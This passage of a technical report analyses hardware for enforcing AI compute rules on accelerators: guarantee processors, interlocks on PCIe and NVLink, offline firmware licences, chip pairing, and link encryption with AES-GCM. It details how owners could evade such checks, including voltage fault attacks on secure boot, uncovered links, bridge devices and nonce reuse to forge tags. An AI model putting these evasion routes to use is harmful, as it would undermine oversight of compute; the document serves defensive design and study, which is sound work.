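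Grouping the kernels would make the log much smaller. Where software replays a recorded sequence, the log could contain one description of the sequence and then a count of its repetitions. With one 1 KB entry per decoding step, the log would grow by only 33 KB/s. Details that change each time, such as which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses, would still need their own entries.

Fast kernels also leave less time for checks. If an accelerator runs 33,000 kernels a second, each may overwrite the previous one's results after about 30 microseconds. An H100's PCIe link can carry roughly 2 MB in that time, which is enough data to recompute about 60 entries of a product of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices. Weights stay in memory much longer, and training keeps many intermediate results for the backward calculation, so the processor could check those later. To check short-lived results, the processor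 would need a faster route to the memory, or the accelerator would have to pause.

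## How could it decide which code and firmware reach the accelerator?

To prevent a forbidden job rather than catch it partway through, the guarantee processor would have to block the job's code before the accelerator runs it. How well this could work depends on how the accelerator starts up and how the server sends it work.

### From power-on to a running kernel

A GPU starts by loading firmware, the low-level code for its internal processors. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) quotes an NVIDIA brief on the H100 that describes a security device which checks the GPU's firmware memory before the GPU can boot from it. This check, called secure boot, accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Rollback protection also rejects versions below a minimum number kept in secure memory, so an owner can't return to an old version with a known flaw.

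This firmware is stored on the GPU's own board, so it does not cross the host link at start-up. An interlock on that link could block updates sent over it, but would need the GPU's attestation to determine which version is running. NVIDIA's driver loads separate firmware for the GPU System Processor from the server's disk. That firmware crosses the link, so the interlock could check it.

Once the GPU is running, the driver turns each program's requests into hardware commands. NVIDIA keeps the code that does this secret, but has published the part of the driver that manages memory. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) describes how they modified the published part to capture the commands sent to an A40, an older NVIDIA GPU. A kernel launch on their system went as follows.

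1. The driver wrote the commands into a buffer in the server's main memory, called the pushbuffer.
2. It added an 8-byte entry to a queue in the GPU's memory, giving the location and length of the new commands.
3. It wrote the queue's number to a GPU register called the doorbell, to signal that work was waiting.
4. The GPU read the queue entry and fetched the commands from the server's memory over the host link.
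5. The GPU passed each command to the right circuit, such as a copy engine for moving data or the compute engine for running a kernel.
6. When the work was finished, the GPU wrote an agreed value to a place in memory that the driver could check.

The CPU only announces the work, and the GPU fetches the commands itself. Very short commands can start large operations. In one trace, 60 bytes of commands started a 64 MB copy.

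An interlock on the host link could act at several points.

| Item | How it crosses the host link | What the interlock could do |
|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware | Only as an update, if at all | Block an unapproved update |
| Firmware loaded by the driver | From the server's disk, when the driver starts the GPU | Compare its hash with an approved list |
| Kernel code and data | Inside the commands if small, otherwise as a separate copy | Hash the code, and withhold it if it is not approved |
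| Queue entry | The CPU writes it to the GPU's memory | Note where the commands are, or drop the entry |
| Doorbell signal | The CPU writes it to a GPU register | Hold it until the checks finish, or drop it |
| Commands | The GPU reads them from the server's memory | Inspect them on the way, and withhold them if necessary |

The doorbell is the easiest item to hold, because the GPU doesn't fetch the new commands until it arrives. Holding the commands is riskier, because the GPU is already waiting for them and PCIe devices treat a late reply as an error.

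Yan and colleagues effectively built a software version of this check. Their driver caught each doorbell signal, paused the program while it read the commands, and then passed the signal on. They could trust the server not to change the commands after the driver read them, but a guarantee processor could not, because an owner might show it harmless commands and replace them before the GPU fetched them. The processor would therefore have to check the commands as the GPU received them, or keep its own copy of the approved commands and send that copy to the GPU.

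It would also need to know what the commands mean. NVIDIA has not documented many of the commands that launch recorded sequences of kernels, so Yan and colleagues measured their size and number instead of interpreting them. The commands also use virtual addresses, so the team had to find the actual memory locations in the GPU's page tables. An independent interlock would need access to those tables and probably NVIDIA's help. Otherwise it might approve a harmless kernel at one address while the GPU ran different code from another.

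### Four admission rules

The guarantee processor could apply rules that range from a simple version check to an analysis of the whole job.

| What it admits | What it has to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Known firmware versions | Signatures and version numbers | It relies on the accelerator to report what it booted |
| Approved kernels | The hash of each kernel against a signed list | Developers keep producing new code |
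| Licensed jobs | The signature, chips, amount of work and expiry date | It has to tell which work belongs to the job |
| Jobs whose compute graph meets a rule | The declared operations, and whether the accelerator performs them | It has to understand the whole job |

A firmware rule is mainly a foundation for the other rules. It would keep out versions with known flaws, but approved firmware can run almost any AI job. An accelerator board also has several components with their own firmware, often from different manufacturers. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that defeats secure boot, in which someone replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the signature check, so that the check wrongly passes. Some chips have defences against this, such as repeating the check.

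Approving kernels would give tighter control, but someone has to examine them first. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes an accelerator that suits this approach unusually well. The IPU's compiler decides in advance which core does what and when data moves, so a single binary file defines the whole flow of the job. Parties that distrust each other can all review the source code, compile it themselves and confirm that they get the same file. A GPU takes commands from the host's software during the job, so even a complete list of approved kernels doesn't fix the order in which they run or the data they use.

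A regulator can base a licence on who is asking and how much computation they want, without seeing the code. Licences could also be used alongside a general rule. Petrie and colleagues suggested in 2024 that trusted organisations might receive licences for larger training runs, and that the processor might lift some limits for workloads that a regulator has signed, such as inference on a model known to be safe.

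A graph rule could tell apart jobs that use the same kernels, which a list of kernels can't do. It depends on the declarations and spot checks described in the previous section, so it is by far the hardest of the four to build.

### Petrie's offline licences

Petrie's 2024 design would put a licence check into the accelerator's own firmware, without a guarantee processor. Reports from two think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, had already proposed the idea. Petrie looked for the simplest version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips.

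1. A regulator signs a small file that contains the chip's ID, a licence number and a number of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10^15 cycles, about six days of work for a chip running at 2 GHz.
2. After secure boot, the firmware checks the signature and the chip's ID, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before. If the chip has no valid licence, it does no computation.
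3. The firmware permanently records the licence number and adds the cycles to the chip's allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The owner can deliver a licence by any route, so the chip needs no internet connection. A stolen chip would soon stop working, and a regulator that discovered a danger could stop issuing licences. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and that a more robust version would take six months.

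The hardest part is stopping owners from using a licence twice. The firmware has to record used licences in memory that the owner can't reset, such as one-time fuses, but the chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare fuse bits. Each licence might then have to last longer, which would weaken the regulator's control. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a fresh random number each time it starts and accept only a reply containing that number signed by the regulator. Owners could also stockpile licences, so regulators might ask for proof that a chip has used its old ones before they issue more.

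Rohlf (2024), a sceptic of such schemes, compares them to digital rights management, the technology that restricts copying of films and games. Rohlf argues that the implementation must be nearly perfect, because one software flaw could unlock every chip, and that patching is difficult when an adversary has the hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) supports licensing through firmware and accepts imperfect security, because the licensing only has to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. Rohlf's objection is much more serious for a treaty, because a state could use the same flaw on all its accelerators at once.

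*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the check across the chip to avoid a single point of failure. Thousands of small circuits would each need a licence and control an essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the functions they control. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100's die. However, this approach needs a new chip design, so it lacks the firmware version's main advantage.

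A guarantee processor could use similar licences to keep its own rules current. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence specify the oldest firmware that the guarantee processor may run. If licences lasted three months, an owner could ignore a new rule for at most three months. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but create more work for operators. An isolated data centre could receive the licences through a data diode.

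### Why approved code can still break a rule

Offline licences only switch a chip on or off. If the guarantee processor is meant to control what the chip does, approving the chip's code is not enough.

Much of the code doesn't exist when the job starts. The driver turns kernels into machine instructions for a particular GPU, and tools such as PyTorch can generate new kernels during a run to suit the size of the data. A fixed list of hashes would reject all of this new code. The parties could instead approve a compiler and have it sign each new kernel, but the compiler would have to run where the owner could not alter it. Compiling everything in advance, as on the IPU, avoids the problem but makes development less flexible.

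An approved kernel can also be used for different purposes. Matrix multiplication, for example, is used in both training and inference. A kernel may branch depending on its data, and in the extreme case it can be an interpreter, which reads a list of operations from memory and carries them out. Someone who controlled the data could then run almost any program without sending new code.

An accelerator may also need few commands after a job starts. Yan and colleagues recorded sequences of up to 2,000 short kernels and launched each sequence as a unit. Launching the longest sequence took 45,476 bytes of commands and several doorbell signals with the 2022 version of NVIDIA's software (CUDA 11.8), but only 2,216 bytes and one signal with the 2025 version (CUDA 13.0). At the rate of 33,000 kernels a second estimated in the previous section, a sequence of that length would run for about 60 milliseconds.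 Some programs need even fewer commands, because a kernel can run in a loop for hours and take new tasks from memory. Vaswani and colleagues also note that IPUs can work through many rounds of calculation without involving the host. The guarantee processor might make one decision at the start of such a job and have no later command to refuse.

Data can also reach the accelerator by routes other than the host link. Other accelerators can send it over the scale-up links, and a NIC can write to the accelerator's memory by DMA. Either could deliver a task list to an interpreter that the guarantee processor had already approved, and might even overwrite approved code after the processor had checked it. An accelerator without an interlock could therefore undermine the rules on every accelerator connected to it.

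Finally, if the host and the accelerator encrypt their link, an interlock between them cannot distinguish approved code from any other. The guarantee processor would need a key or would have to be one of the two endpoints.

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) takes the second approach. In that design, a separate controller on the PCIe network runs the accelerators' driver and NVIDIA's CUDA software. The host sends the controller encrypted tasks and cannot command the accelerators directly while they do protected work. A guarantee processor in this position could check each job before turning it into commands. But it would have to run a large body of complicated software, including NVIDIA's secret driver code, which would make the processor much harder for outsiders to audit.

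The IPU prototype instead uses a small security chip on the board for attestation, key exchange, and starting and ending protected jobs, while circuits in the IPU encrypt and decrypt the traffic at up to 32 GB/s. The small chip can therefore control which jobs start without handling all their data. Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could tamper with the connection between the two chips, and that the prototype does not encrypt the links between IPUs. A secure enclosure around the board would address the tampering risk.

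### Limiting what approved code can do

Petrie and Aarne suggest giving developers access to the accelerator only through a framework with a limited set of functions. Developers could, for example, call a function that runs a training step but could not load their own kernels. The framework could take the model's size as an explicit input and leave out loops that depend on the data. These restrictions would greatly reduce what approved code can do.

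However, the framework has to run where the owner can't bypass it. Yan and colleagues wrote their own commands into the pushbuffer and rang the doorbell without going through CUDA. An owner who controls the CPU could bypass the framework in the same way if it were only software on the server. The guarantee processor would therefore have to run the framework, or at least reject any command the framework had not signed. Developers would also lose some freedom to write faster kernels, which matters to companies that tune their code closely to the hardware. For that reason, a framework seems better suited to serving a finished model than to research on new ones.

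The guarantee processor could also approve work in small portions, for example by limiting the number of kernels in a recorded sequence or refusing kernels whose loops have no fixed end. The accelerator would then need approval often, and the processor could stop the job if a spot check failed between approvals. More frequent approvals would add delay, so the right size for a portion depends on how fast the processor can check it.

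Neither measure helps if forbidden work can reach the accelerator by another route, so every link needs an interlock. Each interlock could refuse data from any accelerator that didn't follow the same rules. Sealing a whole rack and guarding only its outer links would leave the guarantee processor little control over what the accelerators inside sent each other.

None of these measures would be enough alone, but together they could make admission a real barrier for jobs with a stable set of kernels, such as inference on a known model. Frontier training would still depend more on checking the work as it happens, because its code changes constantly.

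### Refusing without destroying the chip

If a job breaks a rule, the guarantee processor's mildest response is to withhold the next doorbell signal. The accelerator finishes its current work and then sits idle with its memory intact, so the job can continue if the refusal turns out to be a mistake. But this does not stop a kernel that is already running and needs no more commands.

Cutting the accelerator's communication stops it from contributing to a larger job. It can still work on whatever is in its own memory, but it can't deliver the results. A partial cut may be more useful. Petrie and colleagues describe a rule under which accelerators exchange data only very slowly by default. An owner can ask for a set of them to form a fast cluster, and their guarantee processors allow this only if the cluster's total speed is below a limit. The limit on traffic to the outside applies to the average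 over several days, so the owner can still load a model quickly at the start. An accelerator that fell back to this rule after a refusal could still run small jobs.

Throttling the power also works on a kernel that is already running. The accelerator slows down but keeps its data as long as the memory has enough power. Switching the power off would erase the HBM, and a training job would have to restart from its last saved weights. Power control needs hardware on the supply line, inside the enclosure, or the owner could connect another supply.

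Even a brief refusal can waste a lot of computing time in a large job, because the other accelerators soon have to wait for the one that stopped. Meta's 16,000-GPU run for Llama 3 had about nine interruptions a day. If each of those GPUs had a guarantee processor that wrongly refused work once a year, the run would stop another 44 times a day.

To keep wrong refusals to one a day across the whole run, each processor could wrongly refuse work only about once in 44 years. If it approved a sequence of 2,000 kernels every 60 milliseconds, that would be one mistake in about 23 billion decisions. Comparing hashes or signatures could plausibly be that reliable, but the classifiers described earlier are far less reliable. A suspicious pattern should therefore lead to more checks or a report, and the processor should block work automatically only when an exact rule has been broken.

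A developer may also struggle to contest a wrong refusal without revealing the job. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could build a small, harmless workload that triggers the same error and show it to the people who wrote the rule.

The worst failures would affect every accelerator at once. If a network failure kept new licences from arriving, a whole data centre could stop when the old ones ran out. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. Losing every signing key would disable the chips permanently, so Petrie would keep encrypted copies in several countries or regions. A faulty update could do similar damage, so Petrie and colleagues would let every device return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as the limit on cluster size. But if those rules contained a security flaw, an owner could refuse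 the repair and keep using the flawed version. In 2024 they still listed recovery from a bad update as a problem for further research.

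## How can encryption stop traffic from going around the processor?

A guarantee processor on a separate chip can only restrict an accelerator that cannot work without it, because the owner could otherwise leave the chip out. If the accelerator has a port that no interlock covers, the owner can send the real data through that port and something harmless through the interlock. Petrie and colleagues call this a major potential downside of their 2024 design, because anyone who intercepted the accelerators before assembly could use them without restriction.

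A small diversion could be enough. If 1,000 accelerators, each ten times as fast as an H100, disappeared from a factory and ran at 40% of their top speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about five months.

Designers have two remedies, which work best together. Pairing stops an accelerator from running without its own guarantee processor. With link encryption, a diverted accelerator can still run, but it cannot communicate with the governed ones because only guarantee processors hold the keys.

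### Pairing the two chips

Petrie and colleagues mention pairing in a footnote and list how to do it securely as an open question. One plausible method is based partly on the offline licences described earlier.

1. During assembly, the factory permanently records the guarantee processor's public key in the accelerator, for example in one-time fuses.
2. Each time the accelerator starts, its firmware sends the guarantee processor a fresh random number.
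3. The guarantee processor signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The firmware checks the signature against the recorded key, and the accelerator does no work unless they match.
5. The firmware repeats the exchange every few minutes, so the owner can't remove the guarantee processor after start-up.

The random number prevents an owner from recording a reply and reusing it. A guarantee processor taken from another accelerator would also fail, because it would sign with a different key.

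The check runs inside the accelerator, so anyone who can replace the firmware, or disturb the chip during the check, can bypass it. The manufacturer also has to cooperate, and accelerators already in use would need new firmware. If a guarantee processor breaks, someone has to record a new key in the accelerator, and anyone able to do that could pair the accelerator with a fake processor. The parties to an agreement might therefore require several signatures for each new pairing.

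Alternatively, the accelerator could depend on data that only the guarantee processor can decrypt. Petrie and Aarne discuss a similar idea for enclosures that lose their key when someone opens them. The protected data could be the accelerator's firmware or its tuned coefficients, which are settings adjusted to make the chip work properly. Firmware is a poor choice, because one employee could leak a copy that unlocks every accelerator. Coefficients that differ from chip to chip would be safer, unless the tuning procedure leaked.

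### What link encryption can and cannot do

With link encryption, each interlock encrypts what its accelerator sends and accepts only data that another approved guarantee processor has encrypted. If an owner splits a cable and feeds a copy of the data to an ungoverned accelerator, that accelerator cannot read it, and the receiving interlock rejects any results it sends back. Petrie and Aarne would use this to restrict a training run to a fixed set of GPUs and to protect the operation counts that travel with the data. It would also stop a thief from reading a model's weights off the cables.

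However, encryption protects only the links that use it. If two accelerators share a link that no interlock covers, they can exchange unencrypted data over it, and encryption on the other links will neither prevent nor reveal the exchange. An H100 has 18 NVLink connections that together carry 900 GB/s. A single connection left without an interlock would still carry 50 GB/s, half the capacity of the network connection that Amazon gives each H100. The 1,000 diverted accelerators could likewise form a cluster of their own, which pairing would prevent but encryption would not.

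Closing an unwatched link therefore requires physical measures or changes to the accelerator. The enclosure could cover every connector, or the accelerator's firmware could disable any port that has not received a key. Inspectors could also ask the owner to account for each accelerator's time, but this would not help with accelerators missing from their records.

An owner might also connect two clusters through traffic that the rules allow. Petrie and Aarne list this as a threat and call the hidden connection a bridge device. It could be an ordinary computer that feeds readable output from one cluster to another, so that two clusters within the size limit work as one that exceeds it. Encryption can't prevent this, because some output, such as answers to users, has to leave in readable form.

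Petrie and colleagues propose a limit on outside bandwidth that would slow such a bridge down. At 1 MB/s, for example, sending the 810 GB of Llama 3's weights once would take more than nine days. But compressing the exchange a hundredfold would cut that to just over two hours, so the limit has to be well below what an uncompressed exchange would need. Petrie and colleagues would exempt data that only the same cluster can decrypt, so owners could still save backups quickly to ordinary disks.

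### Forming a cluster of four devices

Guarantee processors need to agree on keys before a job starts. Petrie and Aarne describe a protocol that combines two kinds of cryptography. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a device's public key, but only the device's private key can decrypt it. Public-key encryption is too slow for bulk data. Symmetric encryption is much faster and uses the same key at both ends, so the protocol uses public keys only to deliver symmetric keys.

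Suppose there are four devices, A, B, C and D, each an accelerator with its own guarantee processor. A sends data to B and C, which each send results to D, and D sends the combined result back to A.

1. The owner declares the network as a list of permitted directions between numbered devices. Here they are A to B, A to C, B to D, C to D and D to A.
2. Each guarantee processor finds its own recipients in the list. A's are B and C.
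3. Each one obtains its recipients' public keys. In the approved version, A asks an outside governance system for permission to send to B and C, possibly with limits on bandwidth or time. The system replies with an approval certificate and the two public keys. In the decentralised version, A looks the keys up in a table stored on the device.
4. Each guarantee processor generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts its outgoing data.
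5. A encrypts its session key once with B's public key and once with C's, and sends each of them the result. The others do the same for their recipients.
6. B and C decrypt A's session key. They may also check that they have approval to receive data from A, possibly using the same certificate.
7. They load the key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data, and the job can start.

Each device then holds its own session key and those of the devices that send to it.

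| Device | Encrypts with | Can decrypt data from |
|---|---|---|
| A | A's key | D |
| B | B's key | A |
| C | C's key | A |
| D | D's key | B and C |

In the approved version, the governance system learns which devices work together and can refuse a cluster that is too large. It can also quickly exclude a device that someone has broken into, by no longer approving connections to it. However, the owner has to disclose the layout of every cluster, and no new cluster can form while the system is unavailable.

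The decentralised version keeps the layout private and works in an isolated data centre. The table only shows which devices are genuine, so the guarantee processors would have to enforce a size limit among themselves. Each would need to check the whole declared network, because devices that checked only their immediate neighbours could form a chain of any length. Excluding a broken device would also require updating the table on every other device.

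The table needs protection too, because if an owner could replace D's entry with their own key, B and C would deliver their session keys to an ordinary computer. Petrie and Aarne expect manufacturers to supply the table in most cases. For an agreement between states, they suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own table, so that third parties can look for differences between the tables.

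The number of public-key operations could become a burden in a large cluster. The four devices need only five encrypted deliveries, but 10,000 devices that all send to each other would need about 100 million. Petrie and Aarne think a central approval service could reduce this work.

### What if a signature algorithm breaks?

Approval certificates, key tables and firmware updates depend on digital signatures. Large quantum computers could forge the kinds in common use, so Petrie and Aarne would prefer algorithms designed to resist quantum attacks, though these are newer and some have failed.

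Beullens (2022), in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, showed how to recover secret keys at the lowest security level of Rainbow, a finalist in the US competition to choose post-quantum algorithms. In July 2026 the designers of another candidate, HAWK, withdrew it the day after Anthropic published an attack that its AI model Claude had found, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

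A guarantee processor might stay in service for many years, so it should not depend on one signature algorithm fixed in its circuits. The parties could replace an algorithm through a signed update. The processor would check that update with the old algorithm, so the parties would have to make the change before anyone could forge signatures. A safer design would require two signatures on every update, made with unrelated algorithms, so that an attacker would have to break both.

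### AES-GCM and the danger of a repeated nonce

For the data itself, Petrie and Aarne propose AES-GCM, a common form of authenticated encryption. AES is a cipher that scrambles a 16-byte block using a secret key K. In AES-GCM, the sender does not apply AES to the data directly. It gives each message a nonce, a number that it uses only once with that key, and runs AES on the nonce combined with a counter. This produces a series of random-looking blocks called the keystream:

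S₀ = AES_K(nonce, 0), S₁ = AES_K(nonce, 1), S₂ = AES_K(nonce, 2), and so on

It then combines each block of data P with a block of keystream to get the encrypted block C:

C₁ = P₁ ⊕ S₁, C₂ = P₂ ⊕ S₂

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The nonce is sent unencrypted with the message, so a receiver that has the key can generate the same keystream and apply XOR again to recover the data.

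This hides the data but does not protect it from changes, so the sender also calculates a 16-byte tag. For a message of two blocks the tag is

T = C₁·H³ ⊕ C₂·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ S₀

where H is a secret number derived from the key, L records the message's length, and the multiplication follows special rules for 128-bit blocks. The receiver calculates the tag again and rejects the message if the result differs. Without H and S₀, an attacker has practically no chance of finding the right tag for an altered message.

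If a sender uses a nonce twice with the same key, it encrypts both messages with the same keystream. For example, suppose the four-bit keystream is 1011 and the messages are 0110 and 0011. The encrypted messages are 1101 and 1000. Their XOR is 0101, which is also the XOR of the original messages. The keystream has cancelled out, so anyone who knows one message can work out the other. An owner may well know one of them, because the accelerator is running the owner's job.

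Repeating a nonce weakens the tags even more. XORing the two tags cancels S₀ and leaves an equation whose only unknown is H. An attacker can solve it to get a short list of candidates for H and then forge tags for altered messages. An ungoverned accelerator could then feed its results into the cluster. Petrie and Aarne therefore warn that a nonce must not repeat even once.

The usual way to avoid repeating a nonce is to count upwards. An 800 Gb/s link that carries 4 KB messages uses about 24 million nonces a second. A 32-bit counter would start repeating after three minutes, while a 64-bit counter would last about 24,000 years. The greater danger is a restart that resets the counter but keeps the old key. An owner controls the power supply and could cause many restarts. The protocol avoids this danger if each guarantee processor generates a new session key every time it starts.

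AES-GCM also suits fast links because the keystream does not depend on the data. A circuit can prepare the keystream in advance, XOR it with the data passing through, and send the tag afterwards, so encryption itself adds almost no delay. The hardware still has to keep up with the link, and the next section covers what that requires.

### One key per sender

Accelerators often send the same data to many others. Since each sender in the protocol has a single session key, A can encrypt a message once and the network can copy it to B and C. With a separate key for each pair, A would have to encrypt the message once for each recipient. A single key for the whole cluster would avoid this too, but then all the devices would have to coordinate their nonces. With one key per sender, each device can keep its own nonce counter.

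The drawback is that an attacker who extracts the keys from B can read everything A sends, including messages meant only for C, and can send C false data that appears to come from A. This is possible because B needs A's session key to read A's messages, and the same key can also encrypt. In a cluster where every device sends to every other, one compromised device would expose all the traffic.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes the alternative of giving each pair of GPUs its own key. A break-in at B would then expose only the traffic that B sends and receives. Separate keys are a better choice for traffic with few recipients, such as the activations that pass between neighbouring blocks of layers.

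Petrie and Aarne suggest a way to limit forgery while keeping one key per sender. A would occasionally use its private key, which B does not have, to sign a hash that summarises its recent messages. C could compare this hash with what it received and discover any forgeries, but only after using the data. Lost packets would complicate the comparison, and the signatures would not stop the attacker from reading A's messages.

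Switches that add up gradients in transit can't usefully add numbers encrypted with AES-GCM, because the sum of two encrypted numbers does not decrypt to the sum of the originals. Petrie and Aarne would therefore make each such switch a member of the cluster with its own guarantee processor. The switch would decrypt the incoming data, add it up, encrypt the result with its own session key and send it on.

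Such a switch would hold the keys of every accelerator that sends to it, up to 72 in an NVL72 rack, so it would be an attractive target and need its own enclosure. The operator could instead turn off addition in the switches, but the accelerators would then have to exchange more data. Current products already involve a similar trade-off. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks multicast, in which an NVLink switch copies one message to several GPUs. Software that relies on multicast has to use another method.

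### Authenticating only some of the data

If an interlock can't encrypt at the full speed of the link, it could authenticate a random sample of the traffic. Petrie and Aarne outline how this might work.

1. When two guarantee processors connect, one uses public-key encryption to send the other a symmetric key and a random seed.
2. The seed determines which blocks of data will carry a real tag. After each of these, the sender skips a random number of blocks between 0 and 2N, so the average gap is N.
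3. Every other block carries a fake tag that looks the same to anyone without the key.
4. The receiver checks a random selection of the real tags.

With N = 100, the sender calculates a real tag for about 1% of the blocks. For an H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink traffic, that is about 9 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid found that a single CPU core can process nearly 14 GB/s with AES-GCM, so a small circuit should be able to handle 9 GB/s.

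If the receiver checks half of the real tags, or about 0.5% of all blocks, the formula for sampled operations in an earlier section gives the chance of noticing a forgery.

| Blocks altered | Data altered, with 4 KB blocks | Chance that the receiver notices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 KB | 0.5% |
| 100 | 400 KB | 39% |
| 1,000 | 4 MB | 99.3% |

An owner who replaced a whole 712 MB gradient exchange would almost certainly be caught. But an operation count fits in a single block, so an owner could alter it with little risk of being caught. Petrie and Aarne would therefore always authenticate the most important blocks, such as those that contain operation counts or parts of the compute graph.

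The scheme also has to hide which tags are real. The cryptographic circuit would need to run constantly, because its power use might otherwise reveal when it was calculating a real tag. An owner could also test a spare guarantee processor to see whether it detects a particular change. To make such tests less informative, the receiver checks only some of the real tags, and its response to a bad one is partly random.

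The main drawback of random authentication is that the data travels unencrypted, so anyone who taps the cable can read the weights, and an ungoverned accelerator can use everything the governed ones send. Random authentication makes it risky to bring outside results into the cluster, but it can't restrict a training run to a fixed set of GPUs. It may be adequate for counting operations, but an agreement that limits the size of clusters would need full encryption. Petrie and colleagues also regard such schemes as more complex and more open to unexpected attacks.

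### What current products encrypt, and who holds the keys

Much of the necessary hardware already exists, because cloud customers want to hide their data from the companies that run the servers.

| Link | Encryption available | Who controls the keys |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe with bounce buffers | AES-GCM between CPU and GPU | The customer's protected virtual machine and the GPU |
| PCIe with IDE and TDISP | The whole link, in hardware | Protected software on the CPU, and the GPU |
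| NVLink on Hopper | None | Nobody |
| NVLink on Blackwell | Up to 8 GPUs, in hardware | Probably the GPUs' firmware, which NVIDIA signs |
| NVLink on Vera Rubin | The whole rack of 72 GPUs | Probably the GPUs' firmware, which NVIDIA signs |
| Scale-out network | Up to 800 Gb/s in the NIC | The operator or its customer |

Asad and Grunseid write that confidential mode encrypts both commands and data on the host link. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) is the part of the PCIe standard that encrypts the link, and TDISP is the protocol a protected virtual machine uses to accept a device as trustworthy. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that both the CPU and the GPU have to support them, and that any PCIe switch between the two should let the encrypted traffic through. An interlock built as a PCIe switch would then receive only encrypted data. Yin and Wang write in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026)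 that mainstream software did not yet include TDISP in May 2026.

Hopper GPUs do not encrypt NVLink traffic, for speed, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. NVIDIA instead offered a Protected PCIe mode, which assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one customer and treats the connections between them as private. This is reasonable when the customer mainly fears other customers, but it does not stop an owner who can tap the cables.

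Blackwell's NVLink has dedicated circuits that encrypt at or near full speed, according to a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*. The software to use them came later, and one user confirmed that it worked on servers with eight B200s. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* describes NVIDIA software that encrypts network traffic at up to 800 Gb/s on Vera Rubin racks.

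None of this would stop an owner from bypassing a guarantee processor, because the encryption is optional. Asad and Grunseid switched it on and off for their tests by setting a bit in each GPU. An owner could switch it off the same way to let two accelerators communicate without encryption. The keys for the host link and the network also belong to the customer or the operator, the parties that a guarantee processor would have to check.

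Yin and Wang found a related gap on a server with eight B300 GPUs. The operator can divide the server into groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs and give each group to a different customer. When they ran two groups of two at once, each customer's system could detect only its own pair. But the operator runs the program that sets the switches' routes, and customers can't verify that program or the routes. A guarantee processor enforcing a limit on group size would face the same problem. It would need its own evidence of which GPUs were connected, because the owner's software could report one layout and set up another.

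The circuits would still be useful if someone else controlled the keys. A manufacturer could write firmware that accepts link keys only from the accelerator's paired guarantee processor and blocks data on any link without a key. Two such accelerators could not exchange unencrypted data, even over an unmonitored cable. The guarantee processor could remain small because it would supply the keys while the accelerator's circuits encrypted the data. Petrie and colleagues ask how flexHEGs and confidential computing could best share this hardware.

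This seems the most practical way to guard NVLink, but it loses part of the appeal of a separate chip. The accelerator could no longer be treated as a black box, because the protection would depend entirely on firmware that only the accelerator's manufacturer can fully inspect. A guarantee processor inside a NIC would be more independent because it could generate the keys itself, but it would protect only the traffic between servers or racks.

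All of these schemes also assume that the keys stay secret. The owner physically holds the hardware, perhaps for years, and Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA did not claim its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Wang and colleagues found that many of the accelerator protections in their survey do not encrypt memory and so can't resist physical attacks. The secure enclosure therefore has to provide the missing physical protection. Fresh session keys for each job would limit how much a stolen session key could reveal, but a stolen private key would let the owner impersonate the device until the other parties excluded it.

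## How much bandwidth, delay and power would it take?

Guarantee processors exchange keys once per job, but an interlock must handle every byte that crosses its link while the job runs. The table compares the H100-era figures that Petrie and Aarne used in 2025 with those NVIDIA now publishes for Rubin.

| Link | H100 and NICs of 2025 | Rubin GPU | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | About 3 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | Reads and writes together |
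| Scale-up link (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 3 TB/s | Both directions |
| Host link | 128 GB/s (PCIe) | 1.8 TB/s, shared by two GPUs (NVLink-C2C) | Both directions |
| Scale-out network | Up to 800 Gb/s, or 100 GB/s, per NIC | 0.45 TB/s | One direction for the NIC, both for Rubin |

Chip makers usually quote bandwidth as the total of both directions, while network engineers quote one direction. An interlock on a Rubin GPU's NVLink would have to carry 1.5 TB/s, or 12 Tb/s, each way. For the GPU's network links, the figure is 1.8 Tb/s each way, which is probably the 1.6 Tb/s of NIC bandwidth per GPU listed by the reseller WWT, plus a quarter of the 800 Gb/s from the data processing unit that four GPUs share. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* puts NVLink-C2C at seven times the speed of PCIe Gen 6, which is right if both speeds are totals for the two directions.

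NVIDIA lowered Rubin's specifications in the autumn (Amir 2026, *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*), so many articles give higher speeds than the current ones. NVLink went from 3.6 to 3 TB/s and HBM from 22 to 19.2 TB/s, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*. Rubin's NVLink is still more than three times as fast as the H100's, so an interlock designed for one generation may be too slow for a later one.

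### How much computing power would encryption need?

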